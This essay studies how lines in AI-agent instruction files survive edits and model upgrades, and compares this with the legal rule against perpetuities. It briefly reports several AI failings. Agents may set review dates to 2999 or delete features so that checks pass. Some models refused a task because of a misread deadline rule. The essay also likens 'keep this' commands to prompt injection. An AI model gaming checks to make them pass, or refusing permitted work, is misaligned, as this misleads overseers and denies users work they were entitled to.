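0.058 + 0.058 × 0.801 + 0.058 × 0.801² + … = 0.058 / (1 − 0.801) ≈ 0.29

Almost all of the risk that editors will delete a line individually has passed after 20 commits. With less rounding, the share of lines that they never delete individually is 74.5%, Chakrabarti's figure. A line that survives its first dozen edits could last as long as the file, with no time limit like those the law has traditionally put on settlors. The model also explains why the file keeps growing even if the project's needs never change. If editors add four lines in every commit, about three stay for good.

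The left-hand column exaggerates the contrast somewhat because it holds the hazard at its highest value. Chakrabarti fitted a constant hazard to the same data and got about 3% per commit, which would leave 54% of lines after 20 commits. That is still well below 75%, and the constant hazard fitted the data much worse than the falling one.

### Forgetting or sorting

A falling hazard could mean that people forget, or that editors remove the bad lines early, so the old lines that remain are mostly good. In the second case, *s* falls with age instead of ρ. Data on deletions can't distinguish the two explanations because they show only the product of *s* and ρ.

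Chakrabarti has two replies. First, people deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as they deleted other people's, which fits the idea that knowing the reason for an instruction makes it easier to delete. But people may also feel freer to remove their own text, whether or not they remember why they wrote it. Second, a model in which lines differ in quality fitted the data worse than the forgetting model. It fitted very badly with the main estimation method, but only modestly worse than the forgetting model with another (0.543 against 0.658, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

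The claim that 74.5% of lines stay forever depends on the choice of model, because it requires extending a curve past the observed commits. In the rival model, the hazard falls more slowly and every line is eventually removed, though it may take a very long time. In both models, old lines face less risk than new ones.

The maintainer's departure mostly helps her instructions survive, because people delete their own lines more often than other people's. In Shanto and colleagues' sample, a typical instruction file had only one contributor, so after she leaves there may be no one editing the file. This is a problem for her successor if a line has gone stale, because Mehtiyev and colleagues found that agents work around stale lines without repairing them.

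### Wholesale rewrites

The estimate of 74.5% doesn't count instructions lost in rewrites, which caused 67.2% of all disappearances. Chakrabarti counted a commit as a rewrite if it removed at least 75% of the instructions in a file that held five or more. The survival model treats the later fate of a line lost this way as unknown, because the editor didn't judge it individually. This makes sense for studying why people delete single lines, but an author who wants her line kept loses it in a rewrite too.

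Chakrabarti's counts give a fuller picture of what happened to the 247,694 tracked lifetimes.

| Outcome | Lifetimes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the file at the end of the recorded history | 122,424 | 49.4% |
| Removed in a rewrite | 84,233 | 34.0% |
| Deleted individually | 40,355 | 16.3% |
| Moved to another file | 682 | 0.3% |

Half of the instructions had thus already disappeared, although many of the others were young and could still go.

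A rough calculation shows how much rewrites change the odds. The study has 1,077 rewrites and 19,267 other commits, so about 5.3% of commits were rewrites. Suppose that they come at random and that each removes exactly three quarters of the lines. A line's chance of escaping all rewrites over 20 commits is then:

(1 − 0.053 × 0.75)²⁰ ≈ 0.44

Multiplying this by the 75% chance of escaping individual deletion gives about a 33% chance of survival. Rewrites aren't spread evenly across projects, so the figure could be far off for any one file. But for a file that people edit often, 33% is a more realistic starting estimate than 75%.

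The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12. In about a third of rewrites, the new text replaced at least half of what was removed, so some rules probably survived in different words. People restored others later. When they added an instruction that restated one the file used to have, 60% of the time a rewrite had removed the original. This suggests that some editors learned what an instruction was for only after deleting it, but it doesn't mean that 60% of removed instructions return.

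The timing of a rewrite is hard to predict. Only 5.0% of the commit messages for rewrites mentioned that the file was too long or needed trimming, and none mentioned that it had stopped working. Files also start growing again afterwards. In the 52 files that Chakrabarti could follow for ten commits before and after the rewrite, the median file lost 73.1% of its instructions in the rewrite, then grew by 4.8% per commit, compared with 2.8% before. The faster growth is uncertain because it disappeared under one of three definitions of a rewrite, but there is no sign that a single rewrite keeps a file short.

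### What recorded reasons change

If editors keep lines because they don't know the reasons for them, writing the reasons down should let them delete more. Chakrabarti tested this on 184 small tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of writing exercises with requirements a program can check, such as a ban on commas. The requirements were hidden. In each round, one model wrote a text using the current list of instructions, and a program reported any failures in vague terms, for example that the word count was off. A second model, with no memory of earlier rounds, then edited the list. It could add or delete instructions but not reword them.

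After 51 rounds without recorded reasons, the lists were on average 211.3% longer than the original instructions that the editing model was trying to rediscover. When the model attached a comment to each instruction and later read the comments, the lists were 1.4% longer. Both kinds of list met 44.0% of the requirements, so the extra instructions didn't help. With generic comments that contained no information about the task, the lists were 147.9% longer.

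The comments that worked recorded the failure that had prompted the instruction, a guess at the hidden requirement, what would prove the guess wrong, and which guesses had already failed. In a shorter test, free-form notes gave almost none of the benefit. For the maintainer, the closest equivalent would be something like "Decimal amounts put the March accounts out by $3.12; delete this rule if the program stops handling money", which is more useful than "this is important".

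The experiment was artificial in ways that matter for her rule. The original lists had only two or three instructions, the requirements never changed, and a missing instruction usually caused a visible failure within a few rounds. The last of these matters most, because a rounding error might not show up until thousands of invoices later, and an editor who sees no failures could conclude that the rule is unnecessary. Neither kind of list was very good, since even the original instructions met only 85.6% of the requirements.

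A smaller test used eleven instruction files from real projects that were later rewritten. A model pruned the old version of each file, either with or without reasons that another model had reconstructed from the project's history. It removed 17.1% of the instructions when it had the reasons and 6.0% when it didn't. Agents then followed 44.2% of the applicable rules with the files pruned using reasons, 37.6% with the files pruned without them, and 37.5% with the projects' own rewrites, which had cut 75.4% of the instructions. This was a single round of pruning with two models as judges, so the result is only suggestive, but better-informed cuts seem to do less damage than sweeping ones.

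### Whether an author should give a reason

For an author who wants a line kept, these results cut both ways. Under the survival model, a line with a permanently recoverable reason no longer benefits from anyone's forgetting. Its hazard would stay at *s*, or 7.2% for an average line, and only about 22% of such lines would survive 20 commits of individual editing:

0.928²⁰ ≈ 0.22

So an author who cares only that her words survive, whether or not they still make sense, should leave out her reasons. But 7.2% is an average over useful and useless lines. If the program still needs the rule about cents, that rule's own *s* is close to zero, and explaining it barely lowers its chance of survival. Giving a reason makes deletion more likely mainly for lines that should be deleted.

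Recording a reason may also make rewrites less likely. Files in which people had recorded at least one reason had 33% fewer rewrites than other files of similar size and age. If the reasons caused this, the chance of escaping all rewrites over 20 commits would rise from about 44% to 58% in the rough calculation above. But the reasons may not be the cause, because people who explain their rules are probably also more careful when they edit them. Still, rewrites remove twice as many lines as individual deletions do, so even a modest effect could outweigh the extra risk.

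Few authors give reasons for their instructions. Chakrabarti found wording such as "because" or "so that" in only 0.9% of instructions. Zarzycki found that 74.0% of directives lacked a reason, which implies that about a quarter had one, but he had a model judge each statement in context instead of searching for particular words. The two studies' results are closer for the kind of reason that worked in the experiment. Chakrabarti estimates that 1.5% of instructions mention the failure they are meant to fix, and Zarzycki found that only 10.8% of projects cite an incident or other evidence anywhere in their instructions.

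The comments in the experiment also had the advantage that the software removed them before the writing model read the list. When that model could read them too, the lists grew longer and the results didn't improve. Comments in an ordinary AGENTS.md aren't removed this way, so the agent reads the maintainer's reason along with her rule. A short reason is probably harmless, and a stated purpose could help the agent when a price is smaller than a cent. A long record of failed guesses would fit better in a commit message, if later editors reliably look there.

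### When a model rewrites the file

The next editor may be an AI agent. Zarzycki found an agent's mark on 24.5% of the commits that changed instruction files, and the true share is probably higher because many tools leave no mark. No study seems to have tracked individual instructions as models repeatedly rewrote them, but there is evidence from a related problem.

In *What Survives Self-Evolution*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the owner of a harness could still recognise a stolen copy after a thief had a model improve it repeatedly. They hid a mark in a table that an agent used in a text-based game. The table listed where to look for 61 kinds of household object, and the mark was the order in which it listed places that were about equally likely to hold an object. The models that rewrote the harness were not told about the mark and were asked only to make the agent play better.

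How much of that order survived a single rewrite depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.3-70B kept 99.9% of it, Qwen3.6 93%, gpt-6-luna 59% and gpt-oss-120b 0.2%. gpt-oss-120b kept so little because it copied a few rows and replaced the rest with a placeholder comment indicating that they were unchanged, and the software then saved this shortened text as the new file. With different software that required only the lines to be changed, the same model kept 96% of the order. Whether an author's text survives may therefore depend as much on whether the next agent edits the file or writes it out afresh as on which model the agent uses.

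Qwen3.6 tended to remove tables that looked arbitrary, often with the stated reason that the data were hard-coded. It changed or lost the table more often when the table used numbers instead of place names. A note above the numeric version made a large difference.

| Note above the table | Table changed or lost in one rewrite | Left after 3 rewrites | Left after 5 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 11% | 2% |
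| Where the data came from | 23.3% | 45% | 27% |
| An instruction to keep the table | 11.4% | 70% | 55% |

The last two columns are extrapolated. If each rewrite destroys the text with probability *q*, the chance that it survives *J* rewrites is (1 − q)ᴶ. For the table with a note on its origin, this is 0.767⁵ ≈ 0.27 after five rewrites. Even the best-protected table has only slightly more than a 50% chance of surviving that many. This is the constant-hazard case again, because a model that starts each session afresh is as likely to delete an old line as a new one.

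Li and colleagues didn't measure survival over many rewrites, and their single-rewrite rates predicted the full runs poorly. In the full runs, Qwen3.6 lost the table in 20 of 68 accepted rewrites without a note, 6 of 50 with the note on its origin, and 0 of 46 with the instruction to keep it. These loss rates were all lower than in the single-rewrite tests, but the order was the same. An unrelated comment of equal length gave no detectable protection, so the content of the notes made the difference.

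The notes' effects varied by model. For gpt-6-luna, the note on the table's origin made no detectable difference, and the instruction to keep the table cut losses only from 62.7% to 38.2%. A data table in program code also differs from a rule in AGENTS.md, which a model may recognise as deliberate.

The maintainer could still add a few words to her line, such as "Keep this rule when reorganising the file, because decimal amounts have unbalanced the books before". This would give a reason to the people and models that weigh explanations and an instruction to those that mostly obey. Li and colleagues stop short of recommending such instructions. A command forbidding any future model to delete part of a file has the same form as a prompt injection, the kind of planted text that model makers train their models to ignore. Better defences against attackers could therefore also make models more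 likely to ignore her instruction.

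## How long the law lets a settlor stay in control

A maintainer who tells every future editor to keep her line is trying to make her control permanent. English landowners were trying to do the same with their land in the thirteenth century. Over the next five hundred years, judges kept finding ways to free land from the new restrictions that landowners' lawyers devised.

### Entails and the lawsuits that broke them

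In 1285, Parliament passed the statute De Donis Conditionalibus ("on conditional gifts"), which allowed a landowner to give land to a man and "the heirs of his body". The land then passed from eldest child to eldest child until the family died out. Lawyers called this a fee tail, or entail. *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (Cronan, 2023) treats the entail as the first perpetuity.

The holder of an entail could sell the use of the land only for his lifetime. A lender who accepted the land as security could lose that security when the borrower died, and the holder had little reason to pay for improvements beyond what kept up his income. By the fifteenth century, families held much of England's land in entail.

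The courts let holders of entailed land escape the entail through a staged lawsuit called a common recovery. Suppose William holds an entailed farm and wants to sell it. He arranges for a friend to sue him, claiming a better right to the farm. William replies that a third man must defend the title. The third man loses, the court awards the farm to the friend, and the friend transfers it back to William free of the entail. In theory William's children lose nothing, because the third man now owes them land of equal value, but William has chosen a man who owns none. By 1472 the judges had made clear that this would work.

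Landowners' lawyers responded with the strict settlement, which ensured that no adult held the entail while in possession of the land. When the heir married, he exchanged his future entail for a right to the land for life, and the entail went to his unborn sons. A son could stage a lawsuit to break the entail once he had grown up and inherited, so the family had to persuade each heir to sign a new settlement. The dead thus controlled the land for only one generation at a time, although Cronan notes that family expectations usually kept the arrangement going.

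### The Duke of Norfolk's Case

Lawyers also wrote gifts that would move property from one person to another if some event happened later. The Earl of Arundel made such a plan for his sons. The eldest, Thomas, was mentally incapable, so the earl expected the second son, Henry, to inherit the main family estate. Until then Henry would have another property, which would pass to a younger brother, Charles, once Henry inherited. Henry did inherit, but he refused to give up the other property, and Charles sued.

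In the Duke of Norfolk's Case (1682), Lord Nottingham decided for Charles. The event would happen, if at all, by the death of someone already living, and he saw no harm in waiting that long. He declined to set an exact limit, suggesting only that it would come "when any inconvenience appears".

Later judges took about 150 years to replace "inconvenience" with a fixed limit. By 1736 they had allowed a settlor's control to last up to 21 years after the end of a life, to give an heir who was still a child time to grow up. In *Cadell v Palmer* (1833), the House of Lords confirmed that a settlor could use the 21 years whether or not there was a child.

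Dukeminier and Krier explain the reasoning behind this period in *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* (2003). Judges respected a father's decisions about his living relatives because he knew them and could judge which of them would ruin the estate, but he could know nothing about people who weren't born yet. They therefore let his control extend roughly as far as his knowledge did, plus the time the next generation needed to reach adulthood.

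### A valid gift and a void one

John Chipman Gray, a Harvard law professor, gave the rule against perpetuities its standard wording: "No interest is good unless it must vest, if at all," within 21 years after "some life in being at the creation of the interest".

An interest vests when someone gets a fixed right to the property, even if they have to wait to use it. If the widow leaves her house to her brother for his life and then to her niece Clara, Clara's right vests at once, though she can't move in until he dies. If the house goes instead to the first niece who becomes a doctor, nobody has a fixed right until one does. A life in being is a person alive when the gift takes effect, which for a will is when its maker dies.

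The most important word in Gray's sentence is "must". Under the traditional rule, a court asks whether, as of the day the interest was created, it could possibly vest too late, however unlikely that is.

Suppose the widow dies leaving a daughter with two small children, and her will gives money to "those of my daughter's children who reach 21". A court would reason as follows:

1. The daughter is alive when the widow dies, so she is a life in being.
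2. Every child she ever has will be born by the time she dies.
3. Each child will therefore reach 21, or die first, within 21 years of the daughter's death.
4. No share can vest too late, so the gift is valid.

Now suppose the will says 25 instead of 21:

1. The daughter could have a third child after the widow's death, and that child wouldn't be a life in being.
2. The daughter and her two older children could all die when the third child is three.
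3. The third child would then reach 25 after another 22 years, which is one year too late.
4. The gift is to a group, so if one member's share could vest too late, the whole gift is void, including the older children's shares.

The rule limits when rights become fixed, rather than directly limiting how long a trust lasts. Butler (2000) points out in *Long Live the Dead Hand* that a trust can continue after the period ends if someone already has a fixed right to the property. In practice, though, the rule ended most family trusts after about a century.

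### Gifts that failed because of impossible events

Testing every possibility led to absurd results. Suppose a will pays income to a woman of 70, then to her children for their lives, and then divides the capital among her grandchildren. The law presumed she could have another child, who might outlive everyone else in the family by more than 21 years, so the gift to the grandchildren was void. W. Barton Leach, a Harvard professor, called this the case of the fertile octogenarian.

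This also happened in a real case, *Ward v Van der Loeff* (1924), where an amendment to an uncle's will depended on how many children his parents, both 67, would have. According to Butler, the House of Lords held that they might have more, and the people who expected to benefit from the amendment got nothing.

Leach's "unborn widow" was another trap. A will might leave income to a man, then to his widow, and then the capital to his descendants living at her death. Even if the man had been married for forty years, his wife could die and he could marry a woman who wasn't yet born when the will took effect. She could then outlive him by decades, so the gift to the descendants failed. Cronan also lists an 1894 case in which the court assumed that a gravel pit might never run out, and a 1953 case in which it was too uncertain that the Second World War would end in time.

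The rule caused trouble for ordinary lawyers as well as their clients. In 1961, California's Supreme Court held that a lawyer who had broken it by mistake wasn't liable for malpractice. Skilled lawyers could lengthen the period by choosing whose lives to count. With a royal lives clause, a trust could last until 21 years after the death of the last of a monarch's descendants who were alive when the trust began. A royal family is large, usually includes babies, and keeps good records of births and deaths. Such clauses are still in use: in 2023, the Walt Disney Company signed an agreement about its Florida land that named the living descendants of King Charles III, in case a court rejected a perpetual term.

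The rule thus voided harmless gifts because of a word or a number, yet a settlor with a good lawyer could get around it and keep control for more than a century.

### Thellusson's fortune

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, tested the rule in another way. He left his family modest gifts and put most of his fortune, around £600,000, into a trust. The trustees had to reinvest all the income until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died. The money would then go to his eldest surviving male descendants. Children already conceived counted as alive, which brought the number of lives to nine.

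Thellusson's family challenged his will in *Thellusson v Woodford* and lost their final appeal in the House of Lords in 1805. He had used only lives in being to set the waiting period, so everything would vest within the time the rule against perpetuities allowed. The rule did not govern whether anyone could spend the income before then.

People feared that one family would end up with a dangerous share of the country's wealth. Parliament responded with the Accumulations Act 1800, which generally limited such saving to the settlor's own lifetime, 21 years after his death, or a beneficiary's childhood. The Act didn't apply to Thellusson's own will, and the last of the nine lives ended in 1856. At 5% interest, the fund should by then have grown to more than £10 million:

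600,000 × 1.05⁵⁹ ≈ 10.7 million

In fact the fund was hardly larger than at the start, because of poor management and the cost of lawsuits. As with Franklin's loans, the compound interest calculations hadn't accounted for the people who would have to manage the money. In 2009 Parliament repealed most of the limits on saving trust income.

A settlor could still do something similar in Michigan. Wellington Burt, who made his money from timber and died in 1919, postponed the division of most of his estate until 21 years after the death of the last grandchild born in his lifetime. The delay complied with the rule and kept the money from his children and grandchildren. His heirs received roughly $100 million in 2011.

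### Waiting to see

Leach proposed that courts consider what actually happened instead of what might have happened. Pennsylvania had introduced this approach, called wait-and-see, in 1947. Under it, the gift to the widow's grandchildren at 25 would be valid if the daughter had no more children, or if the youngest was at least four when she died. Lewis Simes, a professor at Michigan, warned that the change would eventually destroy the rule.

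Wait-and-see raised the question of whose lives a court should wait for. In 1986, a uniform American statute avoided that question by setting a fixed period of 90 years, roughly what the old formula would allow. A gift that was certain to vest within the traditional period remained valid, and any other gift had 90 years to vest. If it did not, a court would rewrite it to match the settlor's plan as closely as possible, much as with cy pres. England adopted wait-and-see in 1964 and a fixed period of 125 years in 2009. Its law reformers chose 125 because it was probably the longest period a lawyer could get with a royal lives clause.

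Fixed periods removed the need to consider imaginary babies and widows, but Dukeminier and Krier object that no principle supports the choice of 90 years. The old formula at least reflected the idea that a settlor should control only what he could judge. Once the law had only a number, legislators could easily choose a larger one, and Florida chose 360 years. A Florida law professor told Dukeminier and Krier about a rumour that legislators had multiplied 90 by four, but was certain only that the choice was arbitrary.

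Lawrence Waggoner, who led the drafting of the 90-year statute, argued in 1988 that an unused part of the waiting period does no harm. His argument holds if people use the period to rescue badly drafted gifts, but not if a settlor plans from the start to use all of it.

### Why American states gave up the rule

The pressure for longer trusts came mainly from tax law. The federal estate tax applies to property that a person leaves at death. A daughter who receives only the income from a trust during her life has nothing in the trust to leave, so for decades families could pass wealth through several generations and pay the tax only once. In 1986, Congress closed this gap with the generation-skipping transfer tax, but it exempted the first $1 million that each person put into such trusts. Congress set no time limit on the exemption because it relied on the states' perpetuity rules, so an exempt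 trust stays exempt for as long as it lasts.

The tax rate is now 40%. If a fortune were taxed at that rate at four successive deaths, the family would keep about 13% of what an exempt trust with the same investments would keep:

0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13

Longer trusts therefore became much more valuable. South Dakota, Wisconsin and Idaho already allowed perpetual trusts, and banks in other states were losing business. Delaware changed its law in 1995, explicitly to remain competitive, and other states followed.

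Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, in *Perpetuities or Tax*, looked at data on trust assets from before 1986 and found that abolishing the rule hadn't brought a state more trust business in those years. This suggests that few settlors cared about perpetual trusts until the trusts saved them money, and that the tax wasn't just a pretext for wanting more control. Waggoner (2014), in *Congress Promotes Perpetual Trusts*, cites their other study, which found that about $100 billion had moved to states with perpetual trusts by 2003. The money went only to states that didn't tax the income of trusts from elsewhere.

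The table shows the limits in Waggoner's 2014 list.

| Longest trust allowed | Where |
|---|---|
| No limit | 19 states and the District of Columbia |
| 1,000 years | Colorado, Utah, Wyoming |
| 500 years | Arizona |
| 365 years | Nevada |
| 360 years | Alabama, Florida, Tennessee |

More states have since allowed longer trusts. Minnesota raised its limit from 90 years to 500 for trusts created from August 2025. *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota* (2025), by Gislason & Hunter, a law firm that plans such trusts, says more than 30 other states already allowed trusts longer than 90 years and fewer than five still follow the original rule. Counts differ because many states exempt only trusts and keep the rule for other property. Cronan, for example, counted just twelve states with no rule at all in 2023.

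States still compete for trust business. Greenleaf Trust's *The Modern Trust* (2026) reports a ranking of states that includes perpetuity law among its criteria and puts South Dakota, Nevada, Tennessee, Alaska and Delaware in the top group. However, some perpetual trusts may not be legally secure. Horowitz and Sitkoff found in *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts* (2014) that nine state constitutions forbid "perpetuities", though five of those states have statutes that allow perpetual trusts.

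### The case against perpetual trusts and the case for repeal

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential statements of the law, voted unanimously in 2010 to call the movement towards perpetual trusts "ill advised". It proposed that a trust end when the last beneficiary no more than two generations younger than the settlor dies. A grandchild born after the settlor's death would count, so the law wouldn't treat siblings differently based on when they were born.

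Waggoner, who was also responsible for that proposal, supports it with a projection of what happens to a trust for all of a settlor's descendants. If each couple has two children, generations are 25 years apart and three generations are alive at once, the trust would have about 450 living beneficiaries after 150 years. After 350 years it would have about 114,500:

16,384 + 32,768 + 65,536 = 114,688

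Most beneficiaries would be strangers to one another, and each could sue the trustee. There would be fewer beneficiaries if distant cousins married, or if family members used powers in the trust to pay out their shares. But paying out money loses the tax exemption, so they have a reason to keep it in the trust.

Waggoner's argument about the wording is closer to the maintainer's problem. A trust written in 1650 couldn't have provided for children conceived after a parent's death, or for adopted children, because English law didn't recognise adoption until 1926. A trust written today will probably have similar gaps in three centuries. The bank that manages it is also unlikely to survive that long in its present form.

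Supporters of repeal answer that the rule no longer serves its purposes. Its strongest justification was that it kept land on the market, but modern trustees can normally sell whatever the trust owns. Butler argues that other legal tools now deal with the remaining dangers more directly. Shepard (2012), in *Which the Deader Hand*, compares the rule to an amputation saw, used where a surgeon needs a scalpel. Thomas Gallanis, as reported by Dukeminier and Krier, notes that many beneficiaries may prefer a trust to outright ownership. A trust can protect people who are bad with money, have creditors or expect a divorce.

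Dobris (2000), in *The Death of the Rule Against Perpetuities*, adds that the public already accepts companies, charities and pension funds that may last forever. This helps explain why few people protested, but it doesn't show that they were right not to, because a company's living directors can change its business, whereas a trustee has to work within a dead person's terms.

The case for repeal is convincing against the old rule but weaker against a limit of 90 years or two generations, which avoids most of the absurd results. Flexible tools help only if someone uses them, and a company that earns fees for managing a trust has little reason to end it. Neither side can yet point to experience, because the perpetual trusts created since 1986 have not yet lasted longer than the old rule would have allowed.

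### A file with no time limit

A perpetual trust can bind people who want to be free of it, but anyone with permission to commit can delete the maintainer's line from an instruction file at any time, without a staged lawsuit. Instruction files therefore don't need a rule against perpetuities to free people from their predecessors' instructions.

But nothing requires anyone to look at the line either. Chakrabarti found that editors rarely delete old lines one at a time, so a line can remain for as long as the project exists unless a wholesale rewrite removes it. The maintainer stays in control because nobody gets round to changing the line, whereas the settlor of a perpetual trust relies on the law to stop others from changing the terms.

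The rule against perpetuities also set a time by which some living person would have the property and could make a new decision about it. A project could get a similar benefit by putting an expiry date on each instruction, or by reviewing the file whenever it adopts a new model.

Automatic expiry would remove too many good instructions. If instructions went stale as fast as the file and folder mentions that Ghimire and Damian tracked, deleting every line after a year would remove about eight good lines for each stale one. It would also come too late for many stale lines, since mentions in that study often went stale within weeks. If the rule about cents expired, nobody would notice a problem until the books stopped balancing.

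Reviewing the file at each model change has a better rationale, similar to the one for lives in being. The maintainer knew the models of her own time well enough to judge what they needed to be told, but she knew nothing about later ones. Cai and colleagues found that developers often add a rule because a model has made a mistake. A new model may not make the same mistake, so such rules are worth reviewing when the model changes. The line about cents depends on how computers store fractions and on how small the company's prices are, so a new model gives no particular reason to reconsider it, though a change in prices does.

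An open-source project as a whole also has no clear date for a review, because its contributors may use several models at once and change them at different times.

### What the rule's history warns against

Much of the rule's complexity came from having to consider at the outset everything that might ever happen. In a repository, a program can check every day whether a date has passed or whether the price list contains an amount below one cent, so nobody has to consider remote possibilities like the unborn widow in advance.

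The history of evasion is only partly relevant to repositories. Landowners paid lawyers to get around the limits because they wanted to bind people who would otherwise have been free. A departed maintainer has no one to do this for them, and the current editors don't need to evade a review date because they can change it. The greater risk is that they change it without thinking. If a check fails whenever a review is overdue, someone may set every date to 2999, which would have much the same effect as Wyoming's thousand-year trust. An agent told to make the checks pass might do the same. In Wynter's experiment, agents sometimes deleted a whole feature to remove a violation.

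Strict settlements show how a review can become a formality. Each heir could refuse, but his family expected him to sign, and he usually did. An editor reviewing dozens of instructions may likewise approve them all at once, especially if the file doesn't say why they are there.

The maintainer could reduce these risks by tying the review to a fact as well as a date:

> Store amounts as integer cents, because decimals caused rounding errors. Review this rule by December 2027, or sooner if any price falls below one cent. Keep following it until someone reviews it.

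The last sentence sets the default if nobody acts. For this rule, keeping the line is probably safer, because losing it could cause errors that no test detects. A rule about the format of commit messages could lapse, since a mistake there does little harm. But a line kept by default can become wrong, and Mohammadi and colleagues found that a wrong written standard led to worse decisions than no standard. The condition about prices therefore matters more than the date, because it can prompt a review as soon as the rule stops serving its purpose.

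Even so, someone has to carry out the review. The maintainer's successor may see the date and ask whether the program still needs the rule, but if there is no successor, agents will continue to store amounts in cents after December 2027.

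## What happens when a new model reads old text

Suppose the company that runs the invoicing program switches its agents to a new model, and nobody edits the line "store all amounts as integer cents" in AGENTS.md. The new model might use cents without being told, which would make the line unnecessary. It might take the line more literally than the old model did and round the charge for each text message to zero. Or it might give the line less weight.

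Unlike a successor trustee, who takes over the duties of the office, a new model takes over only the text in the repository. A change of model may also leave no trace there, whereas an edit leaves a commit that later maintainers can inspect. To find out what changed, someone has to run the same task with both models, or with and without the instruction.

### Five old failures replayed

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran such a test in the personal repository described earlier. Over six weeks ending in October 2026, he recorded 118 agent failures and their fixes. Stale documentation accounted for 48 of them, more than any other kind. But 35 of those 48 came from one day, when he had models audit the whole repository. Without that day, agents' factual errors would have outnumbered cases of stale documentation 20 to 13.

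He then chose five past failures and made two copies of the repository for each, one from just before the fix and one with only the fix added. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the original task three times in each copy.

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old counts in the documentation after adding a task guide | Automated check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
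| Quoting a decision that a later log entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a long dash in a cover letter | Automated check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a git command | Hook that blocks the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

Three of the four tasks that the agent completed thus went right with or without the fix. However, only one of the three really tested whether a written rule was still necessary. In the cover letter task, a written ban on long dashes stayed in both copies. In the git task, no run tried the dangerous command, so the hook had nothing to block. That leaves the reversed decision, and three clean runs are weak evidence even there. A failure that occurs a third of the time would be absent from three runs about 30% of the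 time:

(2/3)³ ≈ 0.30

The original failures had also happened with Claude Opus models and in Google's Antigravity, so the result may come from using a different kind of model rather than a newer one. All the evidence comes from one repository, whose owner wrote most of the fixes himself.

The stale counts came back every time the check was absent. A better model may not solve this, because adding a guide makes the old count wrong no matter who adds it. Audits by models help only in part. One audit by Sonnet 5.5 found about half of 47 known stale statements, and nine audits by three models all missed the same 12.

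The task that Sonnet 5.5 declined involved another rule, which told agents to question inessential work when a deadline was close. The copies contained old deadlines, but the computer's clock showed the current date, so those deadlines looked imminent. Sonnet 5.5 and the earlier Sonnet 5 declined the task in all six of their runs, while the older Sonnet 4.5 did it in all six. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi treats this as a flaw in the set-up, but it is also a case of the same text influencing newer models more.

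He recommends recording which model prompted each rule and, after an upgrade, replaying the original task without the rule. His 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. The maintainer's rule would need a more careful replay, since a few invoices might not reveal a rounding error.

### Rules that a stronger model did not need

Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, gives a clearer example of rules becoming unnecessary. He built a small artificial repository with four conventions that Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke. A tool looked for corrections that a scripted developer kept making, wrote instructions to prevent the mistakes, and retained the instructions that helped in repeated trials.

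One set of four instructions raised Haiku 4.5's success rate on new tasks by 66.7 percentage points. The same set raised the stronger Claude Sonnet 5's rate by 5.6 points, which could be due to chance. The tool then tested removing each instruction and classified two as unnecessary for Sonnet 5. One was a rule about money. Sonnet 5 passed every new money task without that rule, whereas Haiku 4.5 had passed about a quarter of such tasks without any instructions.

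The tool did not mark the instructions about the project's changelog and clock as removable. The clock rule required code to get the time only through the project's own module, a local choice that a model can't learn from other projects. The maintainer's rule about cents reflects common practice, so it is more likely to become unnecessary.

This evidence comes from one set of instructions, and Haiku and Sonnet differ in size as well as generation. The removal test also produced errors. When Giampieri planted a useless instruction, the tool kept it because two tasks passed less often without it, even though the agent had never opened the instruction. A project that prunes its file after an upgrade could likewise keep useless instructions or delete useful ones.

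### The same prompt in five versions of a model

The largest comparison of successive model versions seems to be about reviewing research papers, not coding. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) gave twenty models the same instructions and the same 24 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of the papers acceptable. The share was 46% for Opus 4.7, 54% for Opus 4.8, 17% for Opus 5 and 12% for Opus 5.5, released that September. Human reviewers rated the same papers acceptable in 31% of their reviews.

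Chance doesn't explain the fall. When Guo reran the first and last versions, only one paper's result changed for each version. The share also fell by 52 percentage points between those two versions on 183 other papers drawn at random.

Changing the prompt made less difference than changing the model. Prompt changes moved a given version's share by at most 25 points, while the gap between the first and last versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. In one test, the models were asked to rate papers so that roughly the top 30% would pass. Opus 4.6 passed 92% and Opus 5.5 passed 12%. No model could fill the quota exactly because each review covered a single paper, but the two models applied very different standards under the same instruction.

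The two versions still ranked 57 papers in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. The standard a paper had to meet changed most. This suggests that a change of model is more likely to affect an instruction such as "keep functions short" than one such as "integer cents", because the first leaves the reader to decide where the limit is.

Text can also lose its effect. When Guo replaced Claude Code's long system prompt with a single line, Opus 4.6's share fell to 57%, but none of Opus 5.5's 24 ratings changed. This isn't conclusive, since Opus 5.5 was already rejecting nearly everything, so its share had little room to fall.

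There is much less direct evidence for coding. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a limited manual test in which the same prompts produced the wrong output format with some Claude versions but not others. One function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. The paper suggests that an unannounced change to the service may be the cause, though ordinary variation between runs could also explain it.

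An upgrade may change more than the model. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), coding agents' built-in instructions also change between releases, and only 48% of those changes come with an explanation. If a project updates its model and harness together, it can't tell which one changed an agent's response to AGENTS.md.

### What model makers advise about old instructions

Newer models don't all differ from older ones in the same direction. *Prompt Migration* (2025) quotes OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, which warned that old prompts might fail because the model followed instructions more closely and inferred less of what was left unstated. OpenAI's later guide, *Using GPT-5.6*, describes a model that is better at inferring a user's underlying goal. The more literal model seems more likely to bill text messages at zero cents, and the maintainer couldn't have known which kind of model would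 read her line.

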